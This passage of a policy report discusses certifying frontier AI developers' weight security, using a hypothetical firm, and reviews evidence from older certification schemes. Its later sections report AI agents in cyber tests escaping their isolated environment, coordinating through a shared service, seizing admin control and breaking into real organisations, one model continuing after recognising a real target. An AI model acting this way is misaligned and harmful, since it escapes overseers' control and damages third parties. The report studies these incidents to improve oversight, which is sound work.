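| Result | Northmere did not meet the full profile. It met C1, C3 and C5. It did not meet C2. The assessor could not determine C4. |
| Scope | The weights of all Northmere's models, at every place where Northmere or its cloud host keeps or uses them, and everyone who can reach them, including contractors and the host's staff. |
| Period | 1 November 2025 to 31 October 2026. |
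| Attackers considered | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders. Not foreign intelligence services. |
| Methods | Comparison of all 1,200 access grants with the logs; 30 interviews; vetting records for 150 people; one penetration test of ten working days, starting from an ordinary employee's laptop. The assessor did not run or inspect any model. |
| Exclusions | Theft of training secrets, tampering with models, how the models behave, and unauthorised use of a model without copying it. |
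| Deviations | Engineers used a shared recovery account to open the weights 12 times without approval. Nobody has explained two further sessions. The assessor cannot rule out that someone copied the weights during them. |
| Evidence refused | The host withheld its records of disposed disks, citing other customers' confidentiality. Northmere withheld internal chat messages, citing staff privacy. |
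| Tests | The testers did not remove the decoy file. Security staff stopped the copy after five hours. This was one team using one route. |
| Expiry | 31 October 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs. |

This document certifies only that Northmere met three criteria, and its first line states that Northmere failed the profile. Without that line, Northmere could truthfully advertise that it had "achieved certification on C1, C3 and C5", and few customers would look up the criteria it left out.

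The certificate needs careful wording even for the criteria that Northmere met. For C1, the assessor can write "we found no unlisted copy in the systems we searched", but not "no unlisted copy exists". For C3, the assessor can state that each leaver lost access within one working day, because it checked every case.

The certificate leaves out how the recovery account works and where the backups are, because an attacker would want to know. The insurer and Northmere's board can read those details in the full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company publish a summary together with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair, which would stop Northmere's marketing department from writing its own summary.

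Northmere might prefer to publish nothing. But if developers could withhold bad results, customers would see only the good ones and overestimate the industry's security. The engagement letter should therefore let the assessor list every assessment in a public register, with its scope and result. The register should also include assessments that the developer ended early.

### Expiry and surveillance visits

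A certificate describes a past period, but customers use it to make decisions about the present. The longer it stays valid, the less reliable it becomes for this purpose.

ISO/IEC 27001 certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year to recheck some of the controls. The US Defense Department's top level of cybersecurity certification for suppliers also lasts three years. Government assessors do the main assessment, and the supplier affirms each year that it still complies. Desai points to a joint offering with more frequent testing, which pairs a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and retests the agents every quarter.

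A three-year certificate is too long for a frontier developer, which may move its models to new hardware several times in that period. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's general security and other slow-changing matters once or twice a year. They suggest reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and using automated monitoring for the fastest-changing systems.

A one-year certificate with a short visit each quarter would be a reasonable compromise for Northmere. A control that breaks at a random time stays broken for six months on average before an annual visit, but only about six weeks before a quarterly one. At each visit the assessor could check new leavers, compare suppliers' invoices with the list of copies, and repeat one of the four tests without warning. The test should be chosen at random, because staff who know when to expect a phishing test will be more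 careful at that time.

Between visits, Northmere could automatically send the assessor a weekly count of the accounts that can access the model weights and of the places where it stores the weights. These counts would reveal no secrets about the models. If the number of accounts jumped from 150 to 400, the assessor would know to ask why.

### Events that force a reassessment

Some changes need to be dealt with before the next visit. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when something important changes, but note that nobody has agreed which changes in AI systems are large enough to count. Agreeing on a list is easier for security, because a new building or supplier is easier to recognise than a gradual change in a model's behaviour.

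| Event | What lapses | What the assessor does before restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Northmere moves weights to a new cluster | C1, C2 and C5 for that cluster | Scans it for unlisted copies, checks that its logs cover every route, and repeats the decoy drill there |
| Northmere adds or changes a cloud host | C4 | Obtains the new host's records, checks its settings and interviews its staff |
| Far more people gain access to the weights | C2 and C3 | Checks the new people's vetting and a month of their access grants |
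| A major incident, such as a break-in or an unexplained use of the weights | The whole certificate, until the assessor knows the cause | Finds out how it happened, whether a certified control failed, and whether the same weakness exists elsewhere |

Northmere should tell the assessor before it moves weights or changes host, and within three days of discovering a major incident. If reporting an incident will make the certificate lapse, Northmere has a reason to keep quiet. The penalty must therefore be heavier if Northmere hides an incident. The certificate might be suspended for only a few weeks after a prompt report, but Northmere should lose it for concealment.

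Letting each criterion lapse separately keeps the system workable. If the whole certificate lapsed with every new cluster, Northmere would spend much of the year without one, and its customers would soon stop checking whether it was certified.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Suspension is for questions that are still open, while the assessor investigates or Northmere repairs a fault. The certificate stays on the public register, marked as suspended. The suspension needs a time limit, perhaps three months, because otherwise an awkward case could stay suspended until the certificate expired without anyone having to decide it.

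The assessor should withdraw the certificate if Northmere misses that deadline, blocks a surveillance visit, hides an incident or keeps using wording the assessor has rejected. It should give its reasons in writing and allow Northmere to appeal to someone outside the assessing firm. The certificate should remain suspended during the appeal, so that Northmere can't keep using it for another year by appealing. The assessor should also notify the insurer and the customers who asked for updates, because a hospital that saved a copy of the certificate in March has no reason to check the register in June.

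Ordinary withdrawal affects only the future. If Northmere stops vetting contractors in May, the assessor withdraws the certificate from May onwards, but the certificate was accurate for the period it covered.

If the original evidence for a finding turns out to be false, the assessor must correct the record retroactively. For example, if an investigator later finds that a manager deleted rows from the access log before the assessor arrived, the finding on C3 was unsupported from the day the assessor signed it. The register should then show that the assessor has annulled the finding and which dates the annulment affects. An insurer that relied on the finding to set its price would need to know this before deciding whether to pay a claim.

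## Comparing certificates with later breaches and incidents

An accurate certificate is worth its cost only if certified companies suffer fewer thefts, or if it helps customers avoid the companies most at risk. Nobody can check whether either is true for frontier developers, because no known scheme certifies them against a named attacker. The nearest evidence comes from older schemes for hospitals, government departments, defence contractors and shops. Most of it measures whether organisations followed the rules, which is easier to observe than whether anyone broke in.

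### RAND's comparison of US security regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares seven US schemes that press private organisations to adopt security standards, although one of its tables lists eight. The schemes cover nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for government, and two kinds of sensitive information held by contractors. The researchers chose schemes that differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether joining is compulsory. They did not compare these industries with any that had no scheme, so the study can't show how much difference a scheme makes.

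The researchers conclude that a scheme needs four elements: a leading body with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. When one of these was weak, organisations tended to leave more gaps in their security. For example, some electricity companies did not fully follow their industry's voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry body power to penalise them. The federal office that polices health records covers more than a million organisations, yet at one point had only 60 investigators. Delays in approving cloud services led some federal agencies to use unapproved ones.

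The study's main lesson about verification is that self-assessment isn't enough. The US health department at first relied mostly on organisations' own reports about how they protected patient records. When it began auditing a sample of the organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

Regulators usually respond to the failures they find by giving the organisation a repair plan and a deadline. They rarely impose penalties, which they reserve for serious, repeated or wilful violations. This is reasonable if the organisation makes the repairs, but a customer who reads only that a company is "in good standing" may not know that it still has faults to fix.

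The study sets out four options for AI developers.

| Option | Who has to comply | How anyone checks | Security RAND expects | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Every developer of high-risk models | Inspections, incident reports and break-in attempts by government testers | High | Heavy |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses | Medium | Moderate |
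| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | No formal check | Low | Light |

Mitch and colleagues suggest that government enforcement may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that a lighter scheme may be enough if the risks are smaller. The ratings are their own judgements. They could not tell which existing approach gives the best security, because organisations publish so little about their breaches.

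They also doubt that an industry body could enforce its rules without government powers, citing the electricity and payment-card schemes. The card example doesn't support this well, because card companies enforce their standard mainly by contract. A shop that ignores the standard can face financial penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Insurers and large customers could put similar pressure on Northmere.

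### What GovAssure's reviewers found

GovAssure is closer than most schemes to the assessment in this report because it judges each system against a profile and uses independent reviewers. A British government department chooses its most important systems and scores them itself, and the reviewers then examine them. Between April 2023 and July 2024, 35 departments scored 72 systems and reviewers examined 58 of them, according to first-year figures from Britain's National Audit Office quoted by NIK, Poland's state audit office.

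The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reports significant gaps in the security of those 58 systems, including in keeping track of equipment and software, watching for attacks and planning how to respond. An assessor can check all three largely from records and interviews, so the report is good evidence that such an assessment can expose neglect, even in organisations that handle state secrets.

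The headline findings don't compare the two sets of scores for the same 58 systems, so they don't show how much the reviewers added to what departments already knew. The departments also chose the systems, and the 14 that nobody reviewed may have been better or worse than the rest.

Departments may have lacked the people to fix the faults the reviews found, since one in three government cybersecurity jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. The published findings don't compare later breaches at systems that did well in the reviews with those at systems that did badly.

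### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate for basic defences, such as keeping software up to date and controlling who can use an account. There is some data on what later happened to certificate holders, unlike with GovAssure. *Cyber Essentials decade*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate.

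CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation report* (2024) traces an earlier figure of 80 per cent to the centre's 2023 annual review, which compared certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy. Holding the policy constant is sensible because a generous policy attracts more claims.

In a 2026 press release, the UK government said that organisations with the certificate made 92 per cent fewer insurance claims, "proving it works". This wording is careless, because the total number of claims depends on how many organisations hold the certificate. The Record reported in 2024 that just over 31,000 did, out of more than 5 million that could. Even if certified organisations were as likely as others to buy insurance and to claim, they would make over 99 per cent fewer claims in total. An informative comparison would use the claim rates of insured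 organisations with and without the certificate.

**Even the claim rate may mostly reflect which firms apply.** Suppose careful firms make a claim in 1 per cent of years and careless firms in 10 per cent, and the certificate changes neither rate. If 90 per cent of certified firms are careful but only 10 per cent of uncertified firms are, the claim rates will be 1.9 per cent for certified firms and 9.1 per cent for the others. The certified firms' rate will be 79 per cent lower, almost exactly the earlier figure.

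The 92 per cent figure is harder to explain this way. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, careless firms would have to claim more than twelve times as often as careful ones to produce it. So the certificate probably does some good, unless the two groups also differ in other ways. For instance, firms that got their insurance free with a certificate may forget they have it and never claim.

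Better evidence would come from following the same firms before and after certification, or from offering free certification to a random half of applicants. Surveys of certificate holders are a poor substitute. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that 82 per cent of certified organisations were confident in the scheme, but they had all chosen to join it.

Cyber Essentials is designed to stop common attacks, such as those that exploit out-of-date software. Fewer claims from small businesses would not mean that a similar certificate could protect model weights from a criminal group that specifically targeted Northmere. Claims also include only losses that the victim notices, and Northmere might never notice that someone had copied its weights.

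### US defence contractors' own scores

US defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must follow 110 security requirements. Until recently, the Department of Defense relied on contractors' own statements that they met these requirements and checked only in some cases, according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The department's scoring rules, *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), assign "Low" confidence to self-assessed scores because the contractors produced them.

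According to Mitch and colleagues, a 2019 audit found that a sample of contractors did not consistently apply the required controls. Some had no multifactor login, which RAND expects even at SL1.

Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check*, an older analysis by a security-industry publication, reports that none of the contractors it covered was fully compliant. These companies knew about the rules and were trying to follow them, so typical contractors may have been further behind.

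A company's own security score can be much higher than an outsider's. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment* (2026), a guide by a compliance software company, describes the contractor MORSECORP, which gave itself 104 out of a possible 110. An outside assessor scored the same systems at −142, since missing requirements can take the total below zero. In 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a fraud case. This is one extreme example that became public because of the lawsuit, so it doesn't show how much a typical contractor exaggerates.

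More recent data are harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports a survey of 302 contractors. Their average self-assessed score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share who were very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89 to 65 per cent. Contractors may have inflated their scores to keep their contracts, or they may have learned how strict the requirements were while preparing for outside audits and become more honest about their doubts. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells compliance services and benefits if contractors doubt their own work.

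The US Department of Defense had planned to bring in outside assessors for many contractors in November 2026 under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, but it suspended that phase in July. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports complaints that the requirements cost small companies too much. More than half of respondents to a consultation supported the pause. In the meantime, the department relies on self-assessments and evaluations by its own staff. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the department's reform task force outlined further steps.

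Outside assessments seem to catch problems that preparation misses. MeriTalk reports a survey in which 63 per cent of contractors who had been through an outside assessment said they passed the first time, although 97 per cent had hired help to prepare. These companies had sought assessment before the rules required it, so the pass rate could be lower among other contractors.

These findings show that a developer's own claim to meet a standard is weak evidence, and that an outsider who checks the systems can reach a very different result. They do not show a connection between scores and thefts.

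### Breaches at certified companies

Many companies have lost data while holding a security certificate. Target, a US retailer, had a certificate under PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, in September 2013. Within three months, thieves had used a contractor's login to break in and steal about 40 million card numbers. LastPass, a password manager, had a SOC 2 report in 2022 when an attacker took over an engineer's home computer and used the engineer's access to copy backups of customers' data.

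Both cases involve weaknesses that Northmere's profile is meant to cover, namely suppliers' access and forgotten or poorly protected copies. But a list of breached certificate holders can't show that certificates are useless. Suppose 90 per cent of companies in an industry hold a certificate that halves their chance of a breach. About 82 per cent of breached companies will still be certified, because most companies are.

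Some certificates are wrong when issued. Mitch and colleagues cite a test of the services that scan online shops for PCI DSS compliance. Some services did not consistently detect known weaknesses, so shops with serious unrepaired faults got certificates. This is stronger evidence against a certificate than a later breach is, because the testers knew which faults the scanners should have found.

**Certifiers often conclude after a breach that the company was not compliant.** Heartland, a US card processor, passed its assessment in 2008 and disclosed a huge theft of card data in January 2009. Visa then removed it from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

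The executive's statement could be true even if compliance gave no protection. Investigators search a breached company much more thoroughly than an annual assessor does, and most large companies have some fault to find. In 2020 Verizon, which assesses card security, reported that fewer than 30 per cent of the organisations it checked between annual assessments were fully compliant. If most companies without a breach would also fail a thorough inspection, finding a fault after a breach doesn't show that the fault caused the breach.

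Judging a certificate by a verdict reached after the breach also makes the scheme impossible to disprove, because every breached company leaves the certified group. A fair comparison uses the status that customers could see the day before the break-in. If Northmere lost its weights in March, its certification status in February should determine whether the case counts as a failure or a success for the scheme. The assessor should then establish whether Northmere had changed something since the assessment, the assessor had missed a fault, or the thief had used a route outside the assessment's scope.

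### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Two sets of AI incidents that became public in July 2026 can be examined this way because both companies described what went wrong. In the larger, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems.

The failed control was the test environment's isolation from the internet. OpenAI had given the agents a shared internal service for obtaining software, and the agents found ways to use it to communicate with one another and get out of the environment. The failure was visible well before the break-in.

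| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet through the internal service; around this time an internal team sees an agent do something similar |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff trace the activity to a security test but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After the service crashes, staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it, and shut it down |
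| 7 July | The security tests resume, with new restrictions |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a weakness nobody knew about |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, and connects it to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

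An assessor reading the alarm records after 27 June could have asked why the test continued. A quarterly visit on a random date would have had about a 47 per cent chance of falling between 26 May and 8 July, compared with 12 per cent for an annual visit. Even then, the assessor might have wrongly judged the alarm harmless, as the staff on call did after investigating it.

A clear criterion would help. For example, Northmere could require staff to stop any test in which a model leaves its permitted network, and to restart it only after a named manager has approved the repair in writing. The decision of 27 June would then have obviously broken that rule, whatever the staff on call thought of the risk.

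The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research covers little of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the period OpenAI asked them to examine began on 7 July. That was after the alarm and the discovery of the compromised service, the two events most useful for judging how the company handles warnings.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

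After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run was in April.

The models had instructions to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network, and Anthropic told them that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. In one run, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

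The machines in these tests weren't isolated from the internet, so nobody had to defeat any isolation. An assessor could have discovered this in a few minutes, without running a model, by trying to open a public website from one of the machines. Anthropic agrees that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped. Interviews might also have revealed the problem, because each company might have named the other if asked separately who was responsible for blocking internet access.

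Reading a sample of test records would have been much less reliable. A random sample of 1,000 runs had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six, and the assessor would have needed to sample about 55,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Other runs may have had internet access without causing harm, so internet access would have been easier to find than break-ins.

The next table compares the four kinds of evidence for the main weaknesses in both cases.

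| Weakness | Records | Interviews | Test without a model | Test of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents shared an internal service that could lead outside | Would show the shared service and login | Engineers could explain why agents shared them | Might find a way out, but could miss an unknown flaw | Would show how hard agents try to get out |
| OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm | The best evidence | Could explain the decision | A staged alarm would show how staff respond | Not needed |
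| Anthropic's test machines had internet access | Only if the assessor compared both companies' settings | Could expose the misunderstanding | The best evidence | Possible, but dangerous on a live connection |
| Some models kept attacking real systems | Only after it had happened | Little use | No use | The best evidence |

An assessor could therefore have found three of the four weaknesses, but not the last, without running a model. In Anthropic's tests, an older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI similarly concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning how its models pursued their goals, as of security.

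These judgements also benefit from hindsight. A real assessor would have had hundreds of systems to check, and may not have prioritised a test environment full of fictional companies. Anthropic says that such an environment can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

### What the companies' certificates covered

Both companies had general security credentials, but it is unclear which were still current in July 2026 or whether any covered the environments that failed. The incidents that month therefore may not count as a failure of certification. Anthropic had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO certificates by May 2025. OpenAI has advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report on its API and the business versions of ChatGPT.

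The scope of the companies' audits may well have excluded the research systems. A SOC 2 examination covers the service a company sells, but OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment and reported no effect on customer data or products. Anthropic also ran its tests on infrastructure with no access to customer data. Even if an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate had covered the research systems, the assessor would have checked how the company managed risk and might not have tried to open a website from a supplier's machine.

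Hugging Face is a more direct test because the agents broke into the systems it uses to serve customers. It too has advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report. If that report was current and covered those systems, the breach fell within its scope. This would still be only one case, and the attacker was unusually persistent and used login details that Hugging Face's users had exposed.

Northmere's certificate would not have covered either set of incidents, because neither company reported that anyone had stolen weights. Northmere could add a criterion that every test environment, including a supplier's, has only the network access its design allows, and have the assessor check this by attempting connections.

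The incidents also show that breach statistics can miss break-ins. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed theirs. If either had held a certificate, insurers would have counted it as a certified company with no breach.

### False comfort or a higher floor

On one reading, certificates mainly give false comfort. The faulty payment-card scans are the best evidence for this, because shops received certificates they should not have. The defence contractors' scores also support it, but only for certificates based on a company's own assessment. The breaches at Target and LastPass are weaker evidence, since nobody knows how many similar companies the certificates protected.

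On the other reading, certification forces careless companies to meet a minimum standard, and the assessment exposes neglect. The health audits and GovAssure are good evidence that independent checks find basic faults, but weaker evidence that organisations fix them. The Cyber Essentials claims suggest that certified firms suffer fewer ordinary attacks, but this could be largely because careful firms are more willing to apply.

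The two interpretations are compatible because they concern different attackers and different readers of the certificate. Certification can make a company harder for ordinary criminals to rob, while a hospital may still mistake the certificate for protection against spies. For a frontier developer, the case for raising minimum security standards is fairly strong, since the July incidents involved a supplier's open connection and an alarm that staff did not act on. There is almost no evidence that any certificate keeps out a capable attacker targeting a particular company.

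The schemes could produce better evidence if they published failed assessments as well as successful ones. Researchers could then compare companies that barely passed with companies that barely failed. These companies would probably be about equally careful, so a difference in later breaches would be more likely to come from the certificate, or from the repairs needed to get it.

Comparing certificates with later breaches won't work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of a theft every year, and certification halves that chance for five of them. After ten years, there would be about a 22 per cent chance that the certified group had suffered at least as many thefts as the uncertified group, even if the victims noticed every theft. Northmere's customers will learn more, and sooner, from how its staff handle decoy drills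 and alarms than from counting thefts.
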